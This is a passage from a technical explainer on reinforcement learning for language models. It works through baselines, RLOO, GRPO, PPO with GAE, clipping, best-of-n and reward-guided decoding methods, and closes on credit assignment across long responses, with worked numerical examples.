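If every score is positive, plain REINFORCE makes every sampled response more likely, including the bad ones. The average update over all samples is still correct, because good responses get larger pushes and the probabilities must add up to one. But any small set of samples can push the policy in the wrong direction.

Suppose a policy writes response A or B with equal probability, and A scores 11 while B scores 10. One number, z, controls the choice, and raising z makes A more likely. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the trainer draws A, the update to z is 11 × 0.5 = 5.5. If it draws B, the update is 10 × −0.5 = −5. The average update is 0.25, a small step towards A, but each update is about twenty times larger than that, and half of them move z the wrong way. The trainer would need to average more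 than 400 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the average update.

With a baseline of 10.5 subtracted from the score, drawing A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and drawing B gives −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25. The average is the same and the noise is gone. Real problems have many possible responses, so no baseline can remove all the noise.

The average stays the same for any baseline b that does not depend on the sampled response. The baseline adds −b × E[∇log π(y | x)] to the average update, and

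E[∇log π(y | x)] = Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The same is true at each position in a response, so the baseline can also depend on the text so far.

A baseline also helps show how a shared multiplier can favor particular tokens. If a word makes no difference to the score, it appears in both above-average and below-average responses, and its pushes tend to cancel over many samples. If responses with "eight" score better, the pushes on "eight" add up.

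### RLOO: comparing a response with the others

A running average of all past scores makes a poor baseline when some prompts are easier than others, because it reinforces nearly everything on the easy ones and discourages nearly everything on the hard ones. REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, is the alternative that Ahmadian and colleagues used, in which the baseline for each response is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose that four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6. For the last one, the others average 2, so its advantage is 6 − 2 = 4. The table also shows what happens if the trainer subtracts the average of all four scores, which is 3, and if the trainer then divides by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, which is 1.87:

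| Score | Average of the others | RLOO advantage | Score minus group average | Divided by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −2 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3 | 1.60 |

Training makes every token in the last response more likely and every token in the first two less likely. The third response's score of 3 equals the average, so it affects training only through the baseline for the others.

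Leaving out a response's own score keeps the baseline independent of that response, as required. Including the score does little harm, because it only changes the advantages by a constant factor. In the table, each RLOO advantage is 4/3 of the figure in the fourth column. Lambert shows that with K responses the ratio is always K/(K − 1), which a change in the step size would cancel.

The method has to generate several responses per prompt, which takes a lot of compute when they are long. If all the responses to a prompt get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those scores. This often happens when a checker gives only 0 or 1 and the problem is much too hard or too easy.

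RLOO applies the KL penalty before it calculates the advantages. It adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response, multiplies the total by β and subtracts it from the score. If one token makes a response very unlikely under the reference model, the penalty therefore lowers the advantage of every token in the response.

### GRPO: dividing by spread and length

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a model trained for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO, the usual method at the time, needed a value function that was typically about as large as the policy. The DeepSeek researchers objected that this function took a lot of memory and computation and was hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one received a score. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to each question, 64 in their experiments, and uses the group's average score as the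 baseline.

GRPO is nearly the same as RLOO up to this point, but it also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as in the last column of the table, and divides each response's total update by its number of tokens. Every token in a response still gets the same advantage.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy answers each question ten times. On a hard question with one correct answer, the standard deviation is 0.3. The correct answer's advantage rises from 0.9 to 3, and each wrong answer's goes from −0.1 to −0.33. On a medium question with five correct answers, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages go from ±0.5 to ±1. So the division multiplies the updates by 3.3 on the hard question and by 2 on the medium one. The factor is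 also 3.3 on an easy question with nine correct answers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones, which it describes as the most informative. In the example, the rare response to the hard question does get a larger advantage (3, compared with 1 on the evenly split question), but the average size of the advantages is smaller (0.6, compared with 1). Lambert also sees a case for the extra weight, because a single correct answer to a hard question may be the most useful for the policy to learn from. The division may not matter much for GRPO's success. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trace GRPO's main benefit to discarding prompts where every answer is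 wrong, not to normalising the scores.

Dividing by length also has a drawback: it weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer of 100 tokens lowers each token's probability with a weight of 0.01, while one of 1,000 tokens does so with a weight of 0.001. The policy can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making wrong answers longer. Among correct answers, tokens in short ones get a larger push upward.

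DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and no demonstrations. The model's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues argue that the formula may account for some of the growth. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions, and in their experiments it stopped wrong answers from getting ever longer. *RL in Name Only* (2025) reports related evidence from a simpler training method, which produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones.

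The length bias is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined several popular open-source versions of PPO and found that all of them divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers kept the division from pretraining, where it is harmless because every piece of text has the same length.

Two common alternatives to GRPO's rule are to divide by the total number of tokens in the batch or by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length. Lambert compares the three rules on a response of 4 tokens and another of 7, with equal advantages. Under GRPO's rule, the weight per token is 0.25 in the short response and 0.14 in the long one. Under the batch rule it is 0.18 in both, and with a constant of 7 it is 0.14 in both. Under either alternative, longer responses have more total influence because they contain more tokens.

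GRPO also differs from RLOO in leaving the scores unchanged and adding a separate KL penalty for each token to the training loss. The penalty is β × (q − log q − 1), where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. It is zero when the two models assign the token the same probability and positive otherwise. A token that is unlikely under the reference model therefore incurs its own penalty, even though it shares its advantage with the rest of the response.

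Many developers now omit the KL penalty when a checker supplies the score. Liu and colleagues set its coefficient, β, to zero, arguing that a rule for checking answers, unlike a reward model, stays reliable when the policy writes unfamiliar text. Omitting the penalty also saves the memory that the reference model would need. But the penalty also helps keep the policy's solutions varied. Without it, if every correct answer scores 1, a policy that always writes the same correct solution scores as well as one that can write many.

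### PPO: a value for every token

PPO is an older and more complicated method, which Ziegler and colleagues and then InstructGPT used. It follows the token-by-token reading and tries to give each token its own advantage. Token t receives the reward

rₜ = −β log(π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

with the score added for the last token.

PPO then needs an estimate of how the expected total changed with each token. To get it, PPO trains a value function, usually a second copy of the language model that outputs one number at each position. This number predicts the rewards still to come, and training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and what the response actually received. InstructGPT's value function started from the weights of the reward model. PPO can therefore involve four large models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and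 the value function.

Write Vₜ for the value function's prediction before token t. The token's one-step surprise is

δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ,

which is the reward it brought plus the change in the prediction. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the next value is zero. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds later surprises to this one, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

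Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + ….

In the egg example, the expected score was 3.0 for the prompt, 3.2 after "About" and 3.8 after "About eight", and the reader gave a final score of 4. Ignoring the KL penalty, the surprises are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and λ determines how they combine:

| Token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| eight | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
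| minutes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With λ at 0, a token's advantage depends only on the two nearest predictions. This estimate has little noise, but the value function's mistakes directly affect the updates. If it wrongly predicted 3.8 after "About", "eight" would get no credit. With λ at 1, the predictions between the token and the final score cancel, leaving the final score minus the prediction just before the token. This is the noisier estimate that Nguyen and colleagues used. The value function is then only a baseline, so its mistakes do not change the average update.

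Lambert gives λ = 0.95 as a common setting for language models. With this setting, the last surprise, which contains the actual score, has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, for a token 100 places earlier. Updates to tokens near the beginning of a long response therefore depend almost entirely on the value function's predictions. Ahmadian and colleagues found that scores in training fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0, which suggests that errors in these predictions hurt training more than the reduction in noise helps it.

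### Clipping

Generating text is slow, so trainers often make several updates with one batch of responses. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy wrote it, and then limits the ratio's influence. For each token, it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

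where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. A typical value of ε is 0.2.

Suppose that "eight" had a probability of 0.2 when the policy wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the token stops contributing to the gradient once updates raise its probability to 0.24. If its advantage is negative, it stops contributing once they lower its probability to 0.16. Each limit applies only to changes in the direction set by the advantage. If "eight" has a positive advantage but updates to other words have lowered its probability to 0.15, it still contributes fully to the gradient. Updates to other words can also move its probability past a limit, because all tokens share the same weights.

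Clipping discourages the policy from moving far from its own recent version. That version is updated with each batch, so the policy can still change a lot over many batches. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the frozen reference model throughout training.

Clipping probably does little in ordinary RLHF. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that removing it made no meaningful difference. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping never happens. DeepSeekMath was trained this way, although its algorithm, GRPO, uses the same clipping formula as PPO.

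The limits matter more with more updates per batch, especially for rare tokens. A word with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before its gradient disappears, even if it began the only reasoning that solved the problem. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that makes 16 updates per batch, therefore raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. Another variant, CISPO, limits the size of the ratio but keeps every token's gradient. GSPO calculates a single ratio for the whole response, on the argument that a correction should cover the same text as the score. It uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which stays so close to 1 that the default limits are 0.9997 and 1.0004.

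### What developers use

Open training reports from 2024 and 2025 describe different methods. According to Lambert, DeepSeek used GRPO for its V3 and R1 models. The Allen Institute for AI used PPO for Tülu 3. It made four updates per batch for the smaller models but only one for the largest, 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable. Cohere trained Command A with contrastive policy gradient, which can also learn from responses the current policy did not generate. Kimi k1.5 and Apple's foundation models were trained with variants of mirror descent policy optimisation, which can run on much the same training systems.

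GRPO has become very popular since reasoning models appeared, and Lambert finds that much of the newer work is about keeping training stable in large systems. These systems generate text on one set of machines and update the policy on another. Even with identical weights, the software on the two sets of machines gives tokens slightly different probabilities, and the differences build up over responses of many thousands of tokens. A common remedy is to multiply each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at about 2 so that no token dominates.

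The argument for baselines assumes that the policy being trained also generated the text. When the generating system's probabilities differ from the policy's, the average of ∇log π is no longer exactly zero, and part of each update pushes the weights in the same direction whichever token the system drew. A newer technique, score centering, corrects for this by calculating the average from the generating system's most likely tokens and subtracting it. Lambert reports that many leading labs quietly use it.

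## Can the score steer a response without retraining the model?

PPO, GRPO and their variants change the model's weights. A developer can instead leave the weights alone and use the score when the model generates responses, an approach called inference-time or test-time alignment. The simplest version is to have the model write several responses and keep the highest-scoring one. Other versions adjust the probabilities of individual tokens, so they need a way to judge a response before the model has finished it.

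### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the reference model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The choice of response depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

This procedure creates a new policy with its own probabilities. Take the earlier example of a model with three possible responses: A (probability 0.5, score 0), B (0.3, score 1) and C (0.2, score 2). With n = 4, the user sees A only if all four samples are A, which has probability 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. The user sees A or B if no sample is C, which has probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. So B now has probability 0.35 and C has 0.59. The average score rises from 0.70 to 1.53, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.56. The best possible policy with the same divergence averages 1.55, so best-of-4 is almost optimal here. Best-of-n also does well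 with real models. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023), it gained more reward than PPO for the same divergence when the score was response length.

Many papers state that the divergence of best-of-n is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is only an upper bound:

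KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

In the example, the bound for n = 4 is 0.64 and the true value is 0.56. The difference can be much larger. If a model has only two equally likely responses, the divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the model rarely writes the same response twice, as is usual for long text.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the chosen response can beat a single ordinary response at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the score itself. The table gives both limits, with the divergence in nats, the unit for natural logarithms:

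| Responses sampled (n) | Maximum KL divergence | Maximum win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

The computation grows in proportion to n, but the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples. This keeps the chosen responses close to what the reference model would write anyway, but large changes in behavior take too much computation to be practical. Computers can generate the samples in parallel, but the user still has to wait for complete responses before seeing the first word. Training the model on the highest-scoring responses, as Meta did with Llama 2, can avoid repeating this process for every request.

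### The optimal policy, one token at a time

The best policy for the KL-penalised objective multiplies each complete response's reference probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results. To follow this policy while writing, the model needs a probability for each next token.

These probabilities come from adding up the formula over all complete responses that share an opening. The sum is proportional to the opening's reference probability multiplied by the average of e^(score/β) over the ways the reference model might finish it. Dividing the sum for one opening by the sum for the same opening without its last token gives

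π*(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ∝ π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × E[e^(r(x, y)/β) | x, y₁, …, yₜ].

E averages over the reference model's continuations, and ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to one. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases a steering method on this known formula. In principle, then, scores for finished text are enough to determine the right probability for every token.

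*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has an example that shows why the formula averages e^(score/β) and not the score itself. After one opening, the reference model is equally likely to write a response that scores 6 or one that scores −6. After another, it always writes a response that scores 4. The second opening has the higher average score (4 versus 0), but with β at 1, the first has the higher average of e^score (about 202 versus 55). If the reference model is equally likely to write either opening, the optimal policy chooses the first one 79% of the time. The low score matters little because the policy also steers the next choice, where it almost never picks the continuation that scores −6. With β at 10, the stronger KL penalty makes the policy less able to avoid that continuation, and it chooses the first opening only 44% of the time.

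### Learning to score unfinished text

No one can average over every possible continuation, so several methods train a second network to predict the result. Mudgal and colleagues call theirs a prefix scorer. They train it on responses that the reference model writes and a reward model scores, and it learns to predict the final score from each partial response. A variant called CD-Q instead trains the scorer to match its own average prediction one token later, and uses the real score only at the end of the response. Both versions resemble PPO's value function, except that they always predict the score for a response completed by the frozen reference model. To steer generation, the method multiplies each candidate token's probability by e^(λ × predicted score), where λ sets the strength.

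Controlled Decoding therefore uses the plain average score, and in the example above it would favor the second opening even with β at 1. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for an objective that considers one token at a time and assumes the unsteered model will write the rest. But Zhou and colleagues show that in some simple cases the rule yields less reward than possible or moves further from the reference model than necessary.

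Q♯ instead predicts the whole distribution of final scores, so a developer can change β without retraining the scorer. If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the scorer only has to predict the probability p of a correct answer, and the average in the formula is p × e^(1/β) + (1 − p). For other scores, it predicts a probability for each of several score ranges. The training data also differ, because the steered model writes the first part of each response and the reference model finishes it. The scorer therefore also learns about partial texts that the reference model would rarely produce alone.

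Learned scorers can correct mistakes that training on scores does not fix. In one artificial task, a model has to find the path from the center of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. Ordinary training teaches it to pick the first step at random, so its accuracy is 50% when there are two paths. REINFORCE left accuracy at 49%, while Q♯ and Controlled Decoding raised it to 99.9%.

The results for human preferences are weaker. When Mudgal and colleagues steered token by token for helpfulness and harmlessness, responses hardly improved. This may be because the scorer was inaccurate. It predicted which of two responses people preferred with 63% accuracy, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied its training scores.

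Steering in blocks worked better. The model writes several candidate continuations of, say, 32 tokens, the scorer picks one, and the model continues from there. When the score was the length of the response, choosing among 6 blocks at a time matched best-of-50 in length and divergence. On helpfulness and harmlessness, blocks substantially improved the results, but best-of-n still did better. Blocks let the user start reading earlier than best-of-n does. However, each block can add as much divergence as a separate round of best-of-n, so a response of four blocks with four candidates each could reach 2.5 nats.

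### Learning from comparisons instead of scores

*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) trains a scorer on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reference model writes several continuations from a random point in a response, plus a greedy one, in which it always chooses the most probable token. The scorer learns how likely a continuation is to be preferred to the greedy one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that probability determines the difference between their scores, the only quantity the steering formula needs.

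They tested the method with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy with one answer and with a majority vote among eight:

| Method | One answer | Majority of eight | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 69.1% | 85.8% | – |
| Q♯ with correct-or-wrong scores | 78.4% | 88.1% | 2.65 |
| Q♯ with a reward model learned from comparisons | 67.2% | 78.1% | 2.48 |
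| PITA | 77.1% | 86.2% | 6.15 |

Steering with the learned reward model was worse than not steering. PITA nearly matched Q♯ without access to the true scores, but it moved more than twice as far from the reference model. A vote among eight unsteered answers beat any single steered answer, but it took eight times as much writing. A language model made the comparisons in this experiment, and they concerned mathematics, so the results are weak evidence of how well PITA would learn people's tastes.

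### Why reward models misjudge half-written text

Training a scorer takes time and data, so it is tempting to use an existing reward model instead. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, do this. At each step, their method takes the k most probable next tokens, adds each one to the text so far, and gives the resulting fragments to the reward model. It then picks the token with the highest value of

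log π_ref(token | text so far) + w × score of the fragment,

where w sets the strength of the steering. They report an average reward 19.56% higher than without steering. GPT-4 judged the steered response at least as good in 64.33% of comparisons.

But a standard reward model learns only from complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can give an unfinished response any score. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two finished responses, so it doesn't constrain the scores of unfinished ones. A reward model could fit every comparison perfectly and still give every fragment zero, in which case steering with it would change nothing until the last token. A real reward model is more likely to treat a fragment as a complete response that stops mid-sentence. "About eight"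 would then get a low score even though it is the start of a good answer.

The proof shows what can go wrong but doesn't establish how often it happens. In their summarisation experiment, ARGS raised the average reward from −0.11 to 1.57, measured by a separate reward model. In translation from English to German, it lowered the BLEU score from 31.7 to 29.4, but the standard errors were about 3.5, so the drop could be chance. The worst results come from Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), who compared ARGS with their own steering method. In one of their tests with the model Vicuna, ARGS averaged −11.97, while best-of-1,024 averaged −1.78. Best-of-1,024 used far more computation, but ARGS also did worse than RE-Control, a steering method with a trained value function, which averaged −5.67.

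The 2024 paper's method, PARGS, trains the reward model on fragments of responses. It cuts both responses in a comparison to the same length and treats the winner's fragment as the better one. With enough data, the gap between two fragments' scores reflects how often responses that begin with the first fragment beat responses that begin with the second. On summaries, PARGS reached an average reward of 2.36, about the same as PPO (2.41) and best-of-10 (2.2). On UltraFeedback, a collection of more general prompts, it reached only 0.21, against 1.15 for best-of-10.

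A year later, members of the same group found a flaw in this solution. The score PARGS gives an opening depends on which continuations happen to be in the training data. Suppose one opening can lead to the best response or to two poor ones, and the data compare each of these three with the same rival response. The rival loses to the best response but beats the two poor ones. The opening has then won one comparison in three, so PARGS scores it below the rival's opening, even though only the first opening can lead to the best response.

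Their newer method, FaRMA, scores a fragment by its best possible continuation. Training alternates between fitting ordinary comparisons of complete responses and enforcing a rule that a fragment's score must equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. Rashid and colleagues argue that a fragment's score should not depend on the reference model, since that is the model they want to improve. This is right if there is no KL penalty. As β approaches zero, the highest score dominates the average of e^(score/β), and FaRMA's rule agrees with the optimal policy. With a substantial penalty, it does matter how likely the reference model is to produce each continuation, as in the example with β at 10.

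*GenARM* (2024) changes the form of the reward model instead. As *PARM* (2025) explains, the reward is the sum of the log-probabilities that a second language model gives to the tokens:

r(x, y) = Σ log π_r(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The second model, π_r, learns from comparisons of complete responses, but it provides a reward for each token during generation. Its probabilities must add up to one at each position, so in general it cannot put the whole score on the last token. To steer the response, the method multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by π_r's probability for that token raised to the power 1/β.

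### Searching with complete responses

Another way around the problem is to score only complete responses and use the scores to guide the next attempt. Kanai and colleagues do this with pre-logits, the internal numbers from which a language model's last layer calculates the logits. Their method, AISP, generates 32 responses, each with different random noise added to the pre-logits at every position. It then scores the responses and averages their noise, giving more weight to noise that produced higher scores. The next round uses new noise centered on this average. After 32 rounds, AISP returns the highest-scoring response it has found.

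AISP needs no training and uses as many responses as best-of-1,024. It achieved a higher average reward in all 12 combinations of dataset, language model and reward model. But when GPT-4 compared the responses, AISP won more often in nine combinations, neither method led in two, and best-of-n led slightly in one. Even in its best cases, AISP won just over half of the comparisons and lost about 40%. Some of the extra reward therefore did not make the responses noticeably better.

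AISP is slower than best-of-n for a single prompt because its rounds have to run one after another. Processing several prompts at once reduces the delay. In a smaller test with 32 responses per prompt and prompts of similar length grouped together, AISP took 7.38 seconds per prompt and best-of-32 took 6.83.

### Leaving good responses alone

Most steering methods also change responses that were already fine. Scorer errors can make this worse, because the formula raises e to the power of the predicted score. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) calculate that these errors can shift up to 46% of the next token's probability to the wrong tokens when the predicted scores are off by up to 0.1 and the steering strength λ is 10.

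Their alternative is a filter for safety. A classifier predicts the probability that the final response will be safe, and the method blocks any next token for which this probability falls below a threshold c. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities. With an accurate classifier, the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs is at most

c/(1 − c) × the average of (1 − p)/p,

where p is the unsteered model's probability of answering a prompt safely. If p is 0.95 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.2 disturbs at most 1.3% of safe responses, and a threshold of 0.5 at most 5.3%. Real classifiers make mistakes, which can break this guarantee, so the researchers adjust the threshold on a separate set of safe responses. Errors matter only for tokens close to the threshold, but if many tokens are close to it, the filter can be less reliable than ordinary steering.

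### Steering compared with training

Training is expensive once, while steering adds a cost to every response. Rashid and colleagues' 2025 experiment with summaries by a small Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, shows how large this cost can be. The standard errors of the rewards are between 0.14 and 0.19. DPO stands for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on comparisons:

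| Method | Average reward | Scorer calls per summary | Minutes for 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.98 | 0 | 2 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 603 | 29 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 597 | 32 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 584 | 31 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 53 | 5 |
| PPO (trained) | 2.05 | 0 | 2 |
| DPO (trained) | 2.08 | 0 | 2 |

ARGS made ten calls for every token because it considered ten candidates. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) runs ARGS with 25 candidates. FaRMA scores the whole vocabulary in one call, which explains most of its speed. As Mudgal and colleagues describe it, Controlled Decoding should also need only one call per token, so its time here probably reflects how the researchers implemented it. Even FaRMA took more than twice as long as the trained models and achieved about the same reward. For a model that answers millions of prompts a day,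 training is therefore likely to be cheaper in the long run.

Scoring candidates for each token adds less computation when the scorer is much smaller than the language model. Rashid and colleagues estimated in 2024 that scoring ten candidates per token with a reward model one-twentieth the size of Llama 2 7B adds 47% to the computation, while best-of-10 adds 900%. Zhou and colleagues used a scorer with 1 billion parameters to improve a model with 70 billion, which would take far more computation to retrain.

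Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a developer can undo it by removing the scorer and can set its strength separately for each request. Best-of-n needs only finished text, so it works even when the developer can reach the model only through a company's interface. Most token-by-token methods need the model's probabilities, and AISP needs access to its internal activations.

It is less certain whether a scorer made for one model can steer another. Rashid and colleagues expected a scorer trained on one model's continuations to need retraining for every new model. But when Mudgal and colleagues used their scorer on larger models without retraining it, steering in blocks still did about as well as best-of-n. All of those models belonged to Google's PaLM 2 family, which may have made the transfer easier.

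Steering can also adapt responses to each user without training a separate model for everyone. Mudgal and colleagues combined a scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness with one for length, and changed the balance between them during generation. When they kept responses from getting longer, some of the improvement in helpfulness and harmlessness disappeared. With PPO or DPO, each new balance would have required another training run. *UniARM* (2026) describes two similar methods that use token-level reward models. GenARM combines several reward models using a list of weights, one for each quality, whereas PARM applies the weights inside a single reward model. A service could store such a list for each user, but it would still have to work out the right weights from what the user says or does.

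Developers can also combine steering with training. Mudgal and colleagues steered a model they had already trained with DPO. Choosing among 8 blocks at a time then worked about as well as choosing among 32 without DPO. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between a DPO-trained model and its reference model as the guide. At each step, the method picks the token whose probability DPO increased by the largest factor. It considers only tokens that are reasonably likely under the trained model, because the largest increases often belong to rare tokens that would ruin the text. With one Llama model on UltraFeedback, this raised the average reward from 0.68 for the DPO model alone to 2.21. Best-of-2, which needs about the same computation, reached 0.85.

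## Why does one score not show which tokens earned it, and what does that cost?

A finished response gets only one score, and many different combinations of contributions can produce that score, so it doesn't show how much each token or passage contributed. Working out those contributions is called credit assignment. Token-by-token steering needs an estimate of how each possible token would change the final score. Training could use the same information to reinforce the useful parts of a response and discourage the rest.

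### One score fits many explanations

Suppose a model answers the egg question with "About eight minutes. Anyone should know that." The answer is correct but rude, and the reader gives it a score 2 points below the baseline. Assume for now that each sentence makes its own contribution and that the contributions add up. If the answer contributes a and the remark contributes b, the score supplies one equation:

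a + b = −2.

Any value of a fits this equation, as long as b is −2 − a. The contributions could be +1 and −3, 0 and −2, or −2 and 0. In the last case, the entire −2 comes from the correct answer.

Scoring a second reply narrows the possibilities. If the model answers with only "About eight minutes" and scores 1 point above the baseline, then a is 1 and b is −3. This calculation assumes the reader scores consistently. If each score could be off by half a point, b could be anywhere from −4 to −2. The calculation also assumes the first sentence is worth the same in both replies, but a reader annoyed by the remark might judge the answer more harshly too.

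One score for a 500-token response gives one equation with 500 unknowns, one for each token's contribution. REINFORCE and GRPO give every token the same advantage instead of trying to estimate these contributions. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes a database query that reads from a nonexistent table called "telefone", where the correct query uses "phone". The mistake is in a few tokens, but training penalizes every token in the query.

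### Words that matter only together

More replies do not always settle the question. Suppose a user asks about a poisonous mushroom, and a true answer scores 1 and a false one 0. The model can call the mushroom "safe" or "dangerous", with or without "not" in front:

| | "safe" | "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | 0 | 1 |
| With "not" | 1 | 0 |

Even with all four scores known, no fixed contribution for each word can account for them. "The mushroom is dangerous" scores 1. Replacing "dangerous" with "safe" lowers the score to 0, and so does inserting "not". Making both changes gives "The mushroom is not safe", which scores 1, whereas adding the two effects would predict −1. The additive rule with the smallest squared error gives neither word any effect and predicts 0.5 for all four sentences.

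The two words produce the score jointly, so any rule for dividing it between them is a convention. Some methods take their rule from game theory. For example, *SCAR* (2025) uses Shapley values.

### Credit as a comparison

Credit becomes a definite quantity once someone specifies what to compare the token with. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, defines it as a contrast. Take the text up to a certain point and make two copies. Add the actual token to one and an alternative to the other, finish both in the same way, and compare the average scores:

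credit = E[score with the actual token] − E[score with the alternative].

The definition must also state which policy generates the rest, how far it continues and how the result is scored. Zhang's version also applies to a sentence, a tool call or a conversation turn.

In the mushroom example, suppose the model has written "The mushroom is". Its next word is "not" with probability 0.5, "dangerous" with 0.3 and "safe" with 0.2. After "not", it writes "safe" 90% of the time and "dangerous" 10% of the time. The expected score is therefore 0.9 after "not", 1 after "dangerous" and 0 after "safe". If the model writes "not", the credit for that word depends on the comparison:

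| Alternative to "not" | Who writes the rest | Credit for "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "safe" | This model | +0.90 |
| "dangerous" | This model | −0.10 |
| A word drawn from the model's own probabilities | This model | +0.15 |
| "safe" | A model that picks "safe" or "dangerous" at random after "not" | +0.50 |

So the same word in the same place can have positive or negative credit. The +0.15 is the token's advantage as defined earlier, because a value function averages over the words the policy might have written. Credit also changes when the policy changes, so estimates from early in training can go out of date.

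A trainer can measure this kind of credit by experiment. Zhang shows that if both copies start from exactly the same state, the average difference between their scores is an unbiased estimate of it. For an ordinary response, the trainer can feed the text back into the model and sample new endings, although small numerical differences from the original run can add noise.

Credit is harder to assign when an agent acts on outside systems, because the text may omit something that affects the result. Suppose an agent edits a file directly when a hidden setting is on and uses a tool when it is off. The setting is on half the time, and the agent always succeeds. One possibility is that direct editing always works but the tool would have failed with the setting on. Direct editing then raises the success rate by 50 percentage points on average. Another is that the tool always works but direct editing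 would have failed with the setting off. Direct editing then lowers the success rate by 50 points. The agent's log is the same in both cases. Zhang uses a case like this to prove that text, actions and scores may not be enough to tell even whether an action helps or harms.

### More tokens for each score

The number of tokens that share a score has grown enormously. Zhang gives these typical lengths:

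| Task | Approximate tokens per score |
|---|---|
| Early RLHF, one reply | 500 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | 23,000 |
| One set-up for fixing software bugs, about 64 turns | 131,000 |
| Agent tasks in general | 100,000 to over 500,000 |

An agent task can have at least 200 times as many tokens per score as early RLHF did. A wrong tool call in the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

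Sharing one advantage among all actions also makes the updates noisier. Zhang calculates that the variance of the update then grows in proportion to the number of actions. A task with 100 turns would have 100 times the variance of a task with one, so the noise would typically be ten times as large. Zhang considers a shared advantage workable for a single piece of reasoning, where few decisions are critical, but too crude for long agent tasks.

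### The price when contributions add up

Theorists measure the effect of missing detail by how many scored examples a learner needs. They call one complete sequence of choices a trajectory and its number of steps H. A step can be a token, a sentence or an agent's turn.

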